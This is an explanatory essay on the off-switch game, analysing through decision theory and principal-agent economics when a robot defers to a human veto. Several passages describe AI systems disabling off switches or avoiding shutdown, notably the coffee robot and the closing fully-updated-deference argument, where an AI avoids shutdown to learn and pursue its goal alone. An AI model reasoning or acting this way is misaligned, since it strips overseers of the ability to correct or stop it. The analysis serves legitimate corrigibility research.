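# Value of information and agency structure in the off-switch game: what makes the robot defer

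## The off-switch game and two explanations of its result

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a robot, a human, and a switch that lets the human turn the robot off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used it to ask when a robot that can disable its own off switch has a reason to leave the switch alone. They found that the robot has such a reason if it aims to do what the human wants but is unsure what that is, and if the human chooses well. The proof takes a few lines, but why the result holds is less settled, because two quite different bodies of theory might explain it. One is the theory of decisions under uncertainty, and the other is the branch of economics that studies relationships in which one party acts on behalf of another, such as employees and employers or managers and shareholders.

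### Fixed goals and the off switch

In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments as one way that people might keep more intelligent machines subservient. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI system would have reason to resist being turned off even if no one had programmed it to preserve itself, because staying in operation is a useful step towards almost any goal. Some later commentators have still held that a system would have no reason to resist without such programming.

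The usual illustration comes from Stuart Russell, one of the game's four authors. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so once someone has switched it off, so Russell concludes on a lecture slide that the robot must disable its off switch. Suppose, for example, that the robot's goal counts 1 for delivered coffee and 0 for anything else, and that there is a one in ten chance that a person presses the switch along the way. The robot's expected value is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first.

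The robot has a reason to resist being switched off because its goal is fixed, not because it fears death. Its program counts only delivered coffee, so a hand reaching for the switch is an obstacle, just as a locked door would be. The philosopher Sven Neth thinks the worry applies widely. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), he describes training an agent to optimise a fixed reward function as the dominant paradigm in AI, and notes that in many cases the agent can optimise that function only while it is running.

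An obvious fix is to keep the fixed goal and add a rule. The logician Moshe Vardi has proposed giving the robot the goal of fetching the coffee while not disabling its off switch. Russell (2019) replies in *Human Compatible* that a capable robot could obey the letter of such a rule and defeat its purpose, for example by surrounding the switch with a moat full of piranhas. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried a more careful approach, looking for a way to adjust a given utility function so that the agent would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's group could get was a robot that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

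### The rules of the game

The off-switch game starts from a different kind of robot. It belongs to a family of models that Russell calls assistance games. In an assistance game, a human has preferences and acts on them, and a robot has the sole aim of satisfying those preferences without knowing at the outset what they are. What the human does is the robot's evidence about them. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should conclude that this person wants coffee; it should not start wanting coffee itself. The first formal version had the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. ("Inverse reinforcement learning" is the technical term for working out what someone is after from how they behave.)

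The human and the robot therefore share a payoff. An outcome worth 10 to the human is worth 10 to the robot, and the two players differ only in what they know.

The game concerns a single proposed action, a, whose utility to the human is U_a. Shutdown has utility 0, so the human is better off with the action than with the robot off if U_a is positive, and worse off if U_a is negative. The human knows U_a. The robot has only a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of U_a before the human's choice provides any evidence. When writers on the game say what the robot "believes" or "thinks", they mean this distribution.

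The robot moves first and has three options:

1. Act: do a at once, without consulting the human. Disabling the off switch and then going ahead is one way of doing this.
2. Switch itself off.
3. Defer: tell the human that it would like to do a, wait, and then do whatever she decides.

The human has a move only if the robot defers. She can then allow the action or veto it by switching the robot off. The payoffs, which are the same for both players, look like this:

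| Robot's choice | Human would veto | Human would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U_a | U_a |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | U_a |

In the first two rows the human's opinion makes no difference to the outcome. Deferring is the one choice that lets it matter.

In the off-switch game, the human can veto one action on one occasion, which is less dramatic than the name suggests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present the game as an abstraction in the spirit of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they remark that, at the most extreme, the two players could represent the human race and all of its AI systems. They also list what they left out for simplicity, including any loss of utility to the robot from disabling the switch, the human's uncertainty about what the robot plans to do, and a second human.

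### A worked example: booking a hotel

The robot chooses whichever option has the highest expected utility. To find an option's expected utility, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Acting at once has expected utility E[U_a], the average of the robot's prior. Switching off has 0. Without consulting anyone, then, the robot can secure the larger of those two numbers, and the incentive to defer, written Δ, is whatever deferring adds to it:

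Δ = E[utility of deferring] − max{E[U_a], 0}

The robot does best by deferring if Δ is positive, and by acting or shutting down on its own if Δ is negative. "Incentive" here means only the difference Δ, since the game has no separate reward for deferring or penalty for failing to defer.

Russell illustrates the calculation with a hotel booking, which Neth retells with a robot called Rob and a human called Alice. Rob, Alice's personal assistant, could book her into an expensive hotel but does not know how much she would like it or mind the price. Its prior for the booking's net value to her is uniform from −40 to 60, meaning that every value in that range is equally likely.

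Suppose first that Rob cannot ask. Booking has an expected utility of 10, the midpoint of the range, and dropping the matter (the equivalent of switching itself off) has a utility of 0. So Rob books, despite a 40 per cent chance that Alice would rather not have the hotel. The width of the range doesn't affect this choice, and a robot certain that the value was exactly 10 would also book. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, in general, an agent that cannot learn anything further about its objective behaves the same as one that is certain of the average objective.

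Now let Rob propose the booking and wait. Assume that Alice is rational in the sense that the model requires, so that she approves if the booking is worth 0 or more to her and rejects it otherwise. Three-fifths of the range lies above zero, which gives a probability of 0.6 that she approves. If she does, the value must lie between 0 and 60, with an average of 30. If she rejects the plan, the result is 0. The expected utility of deferring is therefore

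0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

and Δ = 18 − 10 = 8.

Those 8 units come from the bookings that Alice would have disliked. With probability 0.4 the true value lies between −40 and 0, where it averages −20, so these cases lower the expected utility of booking outright by 0.4 × 20 = 8. Alice's veto removes them and leaves the good cases in place.

Russell also mentions a range from −60 to 40, where the average is −10 and a robot that couldn't ask would leave the hotel unbooked. Deferring is then worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, against 0 for not booking, so Δ is again 8. This time the gain comes from Alice approving good bookings that Rob would have passed up.

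### What the theorem states

The off-switch theorem (Theorem 1 of the paper) generalises the example. If the human is rational, deferring has at least as high an expected utility as the better of the robot's other two options. If the robot's prior also gives positive probability both to U_a being positive and to U_a being negative, deferring is strictly better than both.

The theorem does not depend on the uniform distribution, which was used only for convenience. It also does not require the robot to be in serious doubt. A robot that is 99 per cent sure Alice will like the hotel still gains something, though perhaps very little, by asking her, because in this model asking carries no penalty and a rational Alice never gives the wrong answer. Russell gives the result considerable weight. He regards the off switch as the core of the problem of controlling intelligent systems, reasoning that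 people who can switch a machine off may be able to control it in other ways too.

### Two explanations

On one explanation, the robot defers because it learns something from the human's choice. Before asking, Rob does not know whether the booking is good or bad for Alice. Her yes or no settles that question, and asking first lets what happens next depend on her answer. Anyone facing an uncertain decision has the same kind of reason to wait for a free and reliable test. For example, a driller who can survey a site for free has reason to do so before deciding whether to sink a well, even though the rock being surveyed has no authority over anyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken their reasoning to a theorem of decision theory on which free information has non-negative expected value.

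The other explanation places the result in the economics of principals and agents. A principal-agent problem is how to get an agent, who has its own interests and private information, to act for a principal. The standard case is employment. A company hires a salesperson and wants her to work hard, while she would prefer to take things more easily for the same pay. According to the Nobel Prize (2016) background essay on contract theory, the employer in such cases sees only an imperfect measure of the employee's performance. Here that measure might be monthly sales, which depend on luck as well as effort. A flat salary gives her little reason to work hard. Pay based entirely on commission gives her a strong reason, but a run of bad luck can wipe out her income. The company has to design terms that make good work worth her while without putting too much risk on her.

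The off-switch game can be read as a principal-agent problem because the robot acts for the human, one of them knows something the other does not, and the theorem describes an incentive to accept control. *The Off-Switch Game* draws this comparison in a passage on related work, and Hadfield-Menell later titled his doctoral dissertation *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*.

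One could accept both explanations as loose descriptions of the game, since neither conflicts with any step of the proof. They differ on which features of the game produce the result. On the informational explanation, the result depends on the robot being uncertain and the human's decision tracking U_a. If the economic explanation is right, the result should depend on what might be called agency structure, meaning interests that diverge, actions or information that one side can hide, and incentives that someone has designed to manage these problems.

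The difference matters in practice because an explanation of why the robot defers also explains when it will stop. If a booking assistant built along these lines began to reserve hotels without asking, someone who accepted the informational explanation would look for a fault in the assistant's beliefs. It may have become certain of Alice's tastes, or its model of her may treat her answers as nearly random. Decision theorists and statisticians would be the people to consult about correcting the prior or the model of how Alice makes decisions. An economist who studies principals and agents would first ask whose interests the assistant is serving. Perhaps the hotel pays a commission for each booking, and the assistant's objective gives weight to that revenue. In that case a better model of Alice would not help, and might even make the assistant better at selling her rooms she does not want.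 The remedy would have to be changing the payments or auditing the bookings.

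## How the value-of-information theorem yields the off-switch result

If the informational explanation is right, the 8 units Rob gains by asking Alice about the hotel should equal the value that decision theory assigns to her answer as free information. Checking this takes only the theorem and some arithmetic. Writers usually credit the theorem to a three-page 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good, though several people had proved versions of it before him.

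### Good's theorem

Suppose that someone has to choose among several acts, A_1 to A_n, without knowing which state the world is in. She can choose now, or she can first make a free observation with possible results E_1 to E_m and choose afterwards. If she chooses now, the best she can do is take the act with the highest expected utility (EU). If she waits, she will take whichever act looks best in the light of the result. To value waiting, one finds the expected utility of the best act after each result and averages these numbers, weighting each by the probability of that result. According to Good's theorem, this average is never lower than what she can get by choosing now:

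Σ_k P(E_k) × max_j EU(A_j | E_k) ≥ max_j EU(A_j)

The maximum over acts is inside the sum on the left because she picks an act separately for each result, while on the right she picks a single act for all results.

For example, a driller can consult a free survey before deciding whether to drill. A well brings in 60 if there is oil and loses 20 if the site is dry, and the chance of oil is 30 per cent. Drilling now has an expected utility of 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 20 = 4, against 0 for walking away, so without a survey she drills. The survey is favourable at 80 per cent of sites with oil and at 20 per cent of dry ones. The table below splits the expected utility of each act into the part from favourable surveys and the part from unfavourable ones. A favourable survey and oil occur together with probability 0.24, and a favourable survey and a dry site with probability 0.14, so the first entry is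 0.24 × 60 − 0.14 × 20 = 11.6.

| | Favourable survey | Unfavourable survey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | 11.6 | −7.6 | 4 |
| Walk away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better act in each column | 11.6 | 0 | 11.6 |

An agent who chooses now picks a row and receives its total, while one who chooses after the survey picks the larger entry in each column and receives the sum of those entries. The largest entry in a column is at least as large as the entry in any row, so the sum of the column maxima is at least as large as any row total. This proof works for any number of acts and results. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms points out that once the two values are rewritten with Bayes's theorem, they differ only in the order of summing and maximising. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, follows Good's presentation, in which the inequality between a sum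 of maxima and a maximum of sums is a separate lemma with a very short proof.

In the example, the survey is worth 11.6 − 4 = 7.6. A free observation is worth nothing when the same act is best whatever the result. If the survey came out favourable at 60 per cent of oil sites and 50 per cent of dry ones, drilling would still be slightly better than walking away after an unfavourable result. The driller would drill either way, so the survey would be worth nothing to her.

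### What the theorem assumes

Free information costs nothing and, as Neth explains, changes only the decision maker's beliefs, not her options or utilities. The observation must also leave every relevant aspect of the world unchanged. Skyrms illustrates a failure of this condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. Similarly, Rob's proposing the hotel could change how much Alice wants it, a complication that Neth mentions and sets aside.

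The theorem requires the same set of acts to be available after the observation as before. The driller can drill or walk away before she reads the survey, and she can still do either afterwards, whatever it shows. The off-switch game breaks this assumption because a robot that defers cannot go ahead after a veto.

Good also assumes that the decision maker maximises expected utility as the statistician Leonard Savage defined it, with the probabilities of the states not depending on which act one chooses. Skyrms uses a variation on Newcomb's problem to show that the theorem can fail without this feature. In Newcomb's problem, a tester has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a second box, which visibly holds a thousand dollars. Some decision theorists evaluate an act by what it would be evidence for, and recommend taking only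 the closed box. In Skyrms's variation, the tester offers you a free look inside the closed box before you choose. If you follow these theorists, you will presumably refuse, because you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and taking both is evidence that the million is missing.

The last assumption is that the decision maker is certain she will update by conditionalization and then choose the best act. Updating by conditionalization means replacing her old probability for each proposition with that proposition's probability given the evidence. Skyrms describes two people who should not expect to benefit from free information. One is a prisoner who believes that his captor is about to insert a worm into his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. The other is a compulsive loser, who updates perfectly and then picks the worst act available.

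Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion clearly false and examines what the proof presupposes. But the theorem can hold even when the observation makes no proposition certain, which its usual statement doesn't suggest. For example, Rob might hear only a muffled reply and become more confident, but not certain, that Alice said yes. Skyrms, drawing on work by Paul Graves, shows that it is enough for a person to regard the coming change in her beliefs as genuine learning, and in particular to expect her future probabilities to equal, on average, her present ones.

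### Comparing one signal with another

Good's theorem compares having a signal with having none. In the early 1950s the mathematician David Blackwell worked out when one signal is better than another for everyone who might use it. His answer relies on garbling. One signal is a garbling of another if somebody could produce it from the other by adding noise or removing detail, without looking at the world again. If a clerk reverses one in ten of the survey reports by mistake, the reports the driller receives are a garbling of the original survey.

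Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, give the formal definition. Write σ(d | s) for the probability that the original signal is d when the state is s. A second signal with probabilities σ′(d′ | s) is a garbling of the first if

σ′(d′ | s) = Σ_d κ(d, d′) σ(d | s)

where κ(d, d′) is the probability of turning d into d′. The important feature is that κ does not mention s. The clerk's mistakes depend on the report and never on whether there is oil in the ground.

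Blackwell's theorem connects this to decisions. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, lists three equivalent conditions: the second signal is a garbling of the first; someone with the first signal can carry out any strategy she could carry out with the second; and every Bayesian decision maker, whatever her prior and losses, does at least as well with the first. This ranking is only a partial order. If one driller does better with a survey that detects oil and another does better with one that detects gas, neither survey ranks above the other. Good's theorem is the special case in which the second signal has nothing to do with the state, because such a signal is a garbling of every signal.

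In the hotel example, one signal would give Rob the exact value of U_a, and another would give him only its sign. Anyone who knows the exact value can work out the sign, so the sign is a garbling of the exact value and can never be worth more. (Blackwell's earliest results covered only experiments with finitely many outcomes, which excludes a continuous range of exact values. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction.) One would normally expect the sign to be worth much less than the exact value.

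### From Good's theorem to the off switch

Because a rational Alice vetoes the booking exactly when U_a is negative, deferring yields max(U_a, 0), the larger of U_a and 0. With the average taken over Rob's prior, the incentive to defer becomes

Δ = E[max(U_a, 0)] − max(E[U_a], 0)

This is an average of maxima minus a maximum of averages, which by Good's theorem is never negative. In Good's terms, Rob has two acts, a and switching off, and the observation is Alice's answer, yes or no. The act with the higher expected utility is a after a yes and switching off after a no. Alice brings about the same outcomes when Rob defers. Deferring to her therefore has the same expected utility as hearing her answer and then choosing, so Δ is the value of the information in her answer.

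Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the result in a different form, which is easier to interpret. Let G be the expected utility contributed by the cases in which the action is good, and let B be the size of the expected loss contributed by the cases in which it is bad. Then E[U_a] = G − B, while deferring is worth G, because the veto removes every bad case. Subtracting the better of G − B and 0 from G leaves

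Δ = min(G, B)

A robot that would otherwise have acted gains B, and one that would otherwise have switched off gains G. In the hotel example G is 18 and B is 8. Russell's second range swaps the two values, so Δ is the same. The second half of the off-switch theorem also follows from the formula. G is positive if the prior gives some probability to U_a being positive, and B is positive if it gives some probability to U_a being negative. If the prior does both, the smaller of G and B is therefore positive.

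If Rob could learn exactly how much the hotel is worth to Alice, he would book it if the value was above zero and drop it if it was below. Alice approves the same bookings, so the expected utility is again 18, and her yes or no is as valuable as exact knowledge. A graph of the value of Rob's best choice against his expected utility from booking shows why. The line is flat at zero while expected utility is negative, then rises one for one from zero onwards. Alice's answer moves Rob's expectation from 10 to either 30 or −20. Exact knowledge would spread it further, across the range from −40 to 60, consistent with the general result in QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* that more informative signals produce more dispersed beliefs. But this extra spread adds no value, because it doesn't carry either group of points across the kink at zero, and spreading points along a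 straight line does not change their average height.

The equality depends on there being only two options. Suppose Rob could also book a guesthouse that he knows is worth 15 to Alice. The table gives the expected utility of his best policy, depending on what he learns about the hotel before choosing.

| What Rob learns about the hotel | Book it or drop it | Book it, drop it, or take the guesthouse |
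|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 15 |
| Whether it is worth more than nothing to Alice | 18 | 24 |
| Its exact value to her | 18 | 25.1 |

When the guesthouse is also available, Rob needs to know more than the sign of the hotel's value to Alice. If the hotel is worth 5 to her, she prefers it to nothing, and Rob, knowing only that preference, would book it even though the guesthouse would suit her better. A veto is such an efficient signal in the off-switch game because the game has only one proposal and one alternative to it.

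### The incentive under a normal prior

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ for a robot whose prior is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The formula for a rational human takes only a few steps. Let φ be the density of the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Write U_a as μ + σZ, where Z is standard normal. Then U_a is positive when Z is greater than −μ/σ, which has probability Φ(μ/σ). Averaging over those cases gives

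E[max(U_a, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

The second term uses the fact that the integral of zφ(z) from any point c upwards equals φ(c). It remains to subtract whatever Rob can secure without asking. If μ is positive, that is μ, and μΦ(μ/σ) − μ equals −μΦ(−μ/σ). If μ is negative, there is nothing to subtract, and μΦ(μ/σ) is already −|μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ). Both cases fit a single expression:

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

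For μ = 10 and σ = 20, the ratio μ/σ is 0.5, with φ(0.5) ≈ 0.3521 and Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.3085. So Δ ≈ 7.041 − 3.085, or about 3.96. A robot with this prior expects 10 from acting at once and about 13.96 from deferring.

The number 0.3085 is the probability that Alice will overrule what Rob would have done by himself. A small increase in |μ| lowers the incentive Δ by about that probability times the increase, and a small increase in σ raises it by about φ(μ/σ) times the increase. Doubling σ to 40 with the mean kept at 10 raises Δ to about 11.45, while raising the mean to 30 with σ kept at 20 lowers it to about 0.59. These figures agree with the plots in *The Off-Switch Game*, where the incentive grows with the variance and shrinks as the expected utility moves away from zero in either direction.

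The value of information also depends somewhat on the shape of the prior. It is 8 for the uniform prior from −40 to 60, which has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 28.9, and 7.2 for a normal prior with the same mean and standard deviation.

### A sensor in Alice's place

The argument so far, like the proof by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uses only the human's decision rule, a function that gives the probability that she lets the action go ahead for each value of U_a. Alice could therefore be replaced with a sensor that reads the sign of U_a, cuts Rob's power when it is negative, and leaves the power on otherwise. The payoff would be the same for every possible value of U_a, so deferring would still be worth 18 and Δ would still be 8.

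The sensor has no beliefs about Rob and no goals that involve him, and it cannot threaten him, reward him or anticipate his next move. If Δ depended on any of these things, the substitution should have changed it.

The paper makes a substitution of its own that seems to point the other way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it is crucial that the human chooses according to her own utility for each outcome. To show why, they replace her decision with a chance event of fixed probability, as if lightning might strike the robot while it waited. Deferring is then never better than the better of the other two options. In the hotel example, a random breaker that let 60 per cent of bookings through would make waiting worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 less than booking at once.

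But this substitution both removes the human and cuts the connection between the switch and U_a, because the paper specifies that the chance event is independent of U_a. The sensor removes the human but keeps the connection. Alice, the sensor and the breaker each let the booking through 60 per cent of the time, yet waiting is worth 18 with Alice or the sensor and 6 with the breaker. The extra 12 units come entirely from letting the booking through in the right 60 per cent of cases.

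The best reply to the sensor test is that an engineer who wanted to build a device that always read the sign of U_a, Alice's own utility, would first have to specify what she wants, at least for this booking. The off-switch game assumes that Alice cannot write her utility function down correctly, and if the engineer had such a specification, it could go straight into the robot. Alice can look at the proposal and decide whether she wants the hotel without any specification. She has every reason to answer correctly, because she will sleep in the room and pay the bill. On this view, her self-interest makes her veto reliable, as calibration makes an instrument reliable, and an account of the game that omits her self-interest does not explain why the signal is reliable.

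Alice's answer would be less reliable if she had a reason to answer untruthfully. If the game were repeated, for example, she might reject a good hotel to make Rob search harder next time. In a game with only one round she has no such reason, and once Rob has proposed the booking she can do no better than answer truthfully. So the theorem's premise that the human follows a rational policy does have some strategic content, and the game's one-round structure helps make it plausible.

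This seems right as an account of why Alice's veto tracks U_a, but less convincing as an account of why Rob defers to a veto that does. Similarly, geology explains why a driller's survey tends to come out favourable over oil, but it would be odd to say that it explains why she should read a free survey before drilling. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the incentive comes from the robot's uncertainty and from the assumption that the other actor is effective at choosing in line with her preferences. The theorem needs that effectiveness, but it doesn't matter whether it comes from self-interest, as it may well usually do in people.

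Alice's self-interest here is rather harmless. She wants a good hotel if the price is worth it, and Rob wants the same on her behalf. Nobody has designed her incentives, and neither party gains by misleading the other, so the reply adds no agency structure. It is useful in practice, because what a human overseer stands to gain or lose from a veto helps show whether the veto is worth following. The test is limited because it changes the human's side of the game and leaves Rob's goal as it was. A robot that cared about the hotel's commission would have no use for the sign of U_a, whether it came from Alice or from a sensor.

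### When the veto is always right

Rob doesn't need all of Good's theorem to justify deferring to a rational Alice. Suppose the hotel is worth 30 to her. Booking at once yields 30, switching off yields 0, and deferring yields 30. If it is worth −20, the three options yield −20, 0 and 0. In general, deferring yields max(U_a, 0), which is at least as large as both U_a and 0, so deferring is never worse than either alternative, whatever the hotel is worth. It is better than switching off if the hotel is good and better than booking at once if the hotel is bad. Decision theorists say that such an option weakly dominates the others.

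No probabilities appear in this argument. Rob's prior could be badly mistaken about Alice's tastes and deferring would still be at least as good as anything else he could do. The prior affects only how much he expects to gain. Most of Good's assumptions also drop out:

| Assumption of Good's theorem | Does Rob need it if the veto is always right? |
|---|---|
| The observation costs nothing and leaves the state unchanged | Yes |
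| The options afterwards are the same as before | No, because Alice picks the option that Rob would have picked |
| The decision maker maximises expected utility | No, a rule that never rejects a weakly dominant option is enough |
| The decision maker is certain to update and choose correctly | No, because Alice's decision takes effect whatever Rob then believes |

For instance, a cautious robot that judged each option only by its worst possible outcome would value booking at −40 and the other two options at 0, so it would be indifferent between deferring and switching off. Even Skyrms's prisoner, with the worm in his brain, could safely leave the decision to Alice, since his scrambled beliefs would no longer affect the outcome. But Rob must be certain that Alice will always allow a booking with positive utility and stop one with negative utility, and that asking her won't reduce the payoff.

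The driller has no such guarantee. With probability 0.06 there is oil but the survey is unfavourable, and she walks away from a well worth 60 that she could have drilled at once. With probability 0.14 the site is dry but the survey is favourable, and she loses 20 that she would have kept by not drilling. Following the survey is worse than drilling in some states and worse than walking away in others, so a dominance argument can't settle whether she should read it. Only averaging over the states shows that it is worth 7.6 to her. Imperfect signals like this one therefore require Good's theorem and its assumptions about expected utility and correct updating. People's answers about what they want are presumably more like the survey than like the ideal sensor.

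### "Exactly analogous"

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result with Good's in the introduction and again shortly before the proof, both times describing the reasoning as "exactly analogous to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information". They don't call the off-switch theorem an instance of Good's, and the second time they add that the human's decision "in a sense" informs the robot about the sign of U_a. Neth comes closer, writing that the value of deferring looks like an instance of the general principle that learning is valuable, but he adds that the analogy is not perfect.

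The inequality itself is an instance of Good's theorem, rather than just analogous to it. With two acts and a two-valued observation, the sign of U_a, Good's formula gives Δ ≥ 0.

A driller who reads her survey still makes the decision herself and can ignore the survey, whereas Rob hands the decision to Alice when he defers. That is closer to delegation than to observation, so "analogous" is the more accurate word. "Exactly" is also fair, because both remarks concern a rational human, and as long as Alice is rational, Rob would never want to overrule her and the freedom to do so is worth nothing. With a worse signal, that freedom would be worth something. The weak survey comes out favourable at 60 per cent of oil sites and 50 per cent of dry ones. A driller who gets it free and can ignore it can still expect 4. If a contract obliged her to drill when the survey was favourable and walk away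 when it was not, she could expect only 3.8, and she would do better to drill without the survey.

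## The first condition: the robot must remain uncertain about what the human wants

Alice's veto has value for Rob because he might be wrong about the hotel. As he becomes surer that she would like it, she has less to correct. In the plots by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Δ goes to 0 as the standard deviation σ goes to 0, for every mean they use. The formula for a normal prior shows how quickly.

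### How quickly the incentive fades

Suppose Rob always expects the booking to be worth 10 to Alice, and only σ changes. If he didn't ask her, he would book, so Δ equals the probability that she would veto the booking times the average loss that a veto would prevent.

| σ | Probability of a veto | Average loss prevented | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31% | 12.8 | 3.96 |
| 10 | 16% | 5.3 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 2.3% | 1.9 | 0.04 |
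| 2 | 0.00003% | 0.4 | 0.0000001 |

With a narrower prior, Rob expects to be wrong less often and by smaller amounts. Halving σ from 20 to 10 divides the incentive Δ by about five, and halving σ again to 5 divides Δ by a further factor of about twenty. At σ = 2, Δ is one ten-millionth of a unit.

In the off-switch game, asking doesn't reduce the payoff, so Rob has a reason to ask even when Δ is only a ten-millionth. Outside the game, a question takes some of Alice's time and delays the booking. If this lowers the payoff by c, Rob does best to ask only while Δ is greater than c. When c is 0.1, which is one per cent of what he expects the booking to be worth, he stops asking once σ falls below about 5.8. He therefore stops deferring while he still thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that Alice would rather not have the hotel. This may be sensible, since an assistant that asked about everything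 would be a nuisance.

If Rob is certain what Alice wants and she is perfectly rational, he is indifferent between booking a hotel and asking her first. Suppose he knows that the hotel is worth exactly 10 to her. Booking and asking both yield 10, because she will say yes if asked, so he has no reason to disable the off switch or to protect it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for a robot certain of U_a, deferring is optimal if and only if the human is rational. The coffee robot that disabled its switch faced someone who might press it even though they wanted the coffee. Similarly, if Alice rejected one good hotel in a hundred by mistake, a certain Rob would expect 9.9 from asking and 10 from booking, so he would book without asking.

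Rob's incentive to defer can vanish even if he doesn't know the exact value. If his prior were uniform from 5 to 15, he would be unsure how much Alice would like the hotel but sure that she would approve it, and Δ would be 0. His incentive depends on uncertainty about whether she prefers the action to shutdown. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* makes the general point that uncertainty about a utility function matters only while there is still information to gain about it.

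Rob may instead be uncertain about the facts. He might know exactly what Alice likes but not know that the hotel is next to a building site. In a footnote, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give this possibility as a reason to keep an off switch even on a robot that knows the human's utility function. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) similarly treats an agent's objective as settled only if the agent also sees no need for anyone to correct its mistakes in pursuing it.

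### Confidence and accuracy

Δ depends on Rob's beliefs about the hotel, not on its actual value to Alice. Suppose the hotel is really worth −30 to her, and two versions of Rob both expect it to be worth 10, one with a standard deviation of 20 and the other with a standard deviation of 2. If asking costs 0.1, the first Rob asks and Alice turns the hotel down, while the second books it and she loses 30. The second Rob gives a value of −30 practically no weight because it is twenty standard deviations below his mean.

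Asking would have helped Alice greatly in both cases. The overconfident Rob has access to the same reliable veto, and it would help her just as much, but he decides whether to ask based on his own estimate of that benefit. So he is least likely to defer when he is confidently wrong, which is when she most needs him to.

A designer could strengthen the robot's incentive to defer by giving it more doubt than the evidence warrants, but the robot would then produce less value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer building a robot for a customer she doesn't know. She has learned from market research how much customers in general value an action, and the robot will also get a noisy signal of how much this customer values it. She could make the robot more uncertain by programming it to treat that signal as noisier than it is. According to their calculations, the value peaks when the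 robot's uncertainty matches that of a correct Bayesian update.

The loss is easiest to see when Rob must choose what to propose. Suppose customers value a city-centre hotel at 20 on average and a country inn at 10, with a standard deviation of 20 for both. Alice gives rough ratings of 5 for the hotel and 35 for the inn, and the errors in such ratings also have a standard deviation of 20. A correct update weights the customer average and Alice's rating equally, which gives estimates of 12.5 for the hotel and 22.5 for the inn, so Rob proposes the inn. If the designer has told him that the errors have a standard deviation of 60, he gives Alice's ratings a weight of only one tenth. His estimates become 18.5 for the hotel and 12.5 for the inn, so he proposes the hotel.

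The false belief raises Rob's incentive to defer from about 0.3 to about 1.7, but it lowers the proposal's expected utility to Alice, calculated from the correct update, from 22.8 to 14.0. Alice can veto a hotel she dislikes, but she can't use the veto to tell Rob that she would have preferred the inn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss grows with the number of actions available to the robot. They conclude that designers should represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

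### Learning from somewhere else

Even a well-calibrated robot may lose its reason to defer as it learns what the human wants. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation and say that a robot with another source might have an incentive to disable its switch, use that source, and then decide for itself.

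In the earlier choice between the hotel and the guesthouse, proposing the hotel is worth only 18 to Rob, because a veto would switch him off and leave the guesthouse unbooked. If he could disable the switch, learn from her diary exactly what the hotel is worth to her, and then book whichever is better, he would expect 25.1.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this possibility into a general objection. The post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, the research centre Russell founded at Berkeley.

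The argument starts with an AI that considers three utility functions, U_1, U_2 and U_3, equally likely to be the right one. No single outcome is close to optimal for all three. The AI also believes that humans know roughly which is right, in the sense that whatever they pursue for themselves will score fairly well on the correct function. When the AI begins to act on U_1, its programmers move towards the shutdown button. The AI takes this as evidence against U_1 and now gives U_2 and U_3 a probability of one half each.

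At this point Arbital lists five options and later adds a sixth. The scores below are invented for illustration and assume that pursuing the right function yields 100, pursuing the wrong one yields 0, and humans on their own would achieve 70.

| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Carry on with U_1 | 0 |
| Switch to U_2 | 50 |
| Switch to U_3 | 50 |
| Find the best compromise between U_2 and U_3 | 55 |
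| Shut down and leave matters to the humans | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which function is right, then pursue it | 100, less the cost of learning |

Shutdown is the best of the first five options. The AI defers because the humans would pursue the right goal, whereas it can only compromise between the candidate goals. It doesn't have to think that humans are better than it is at achieving things. Its deference also depends on what the candidates are. Arbital notes that if the only possibilities were that paperclips matter and that staples matter, a universe filled half with each would probably beat anything that humans would do, and the AI would not defer.

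The sixth option removes the humans' advantage. Once the AI has learned which function is right, it can pursue the same goal more accurately than the humans can, so it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee learning this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown even beforehand, since shutdown would prevent it from learning and acting later.

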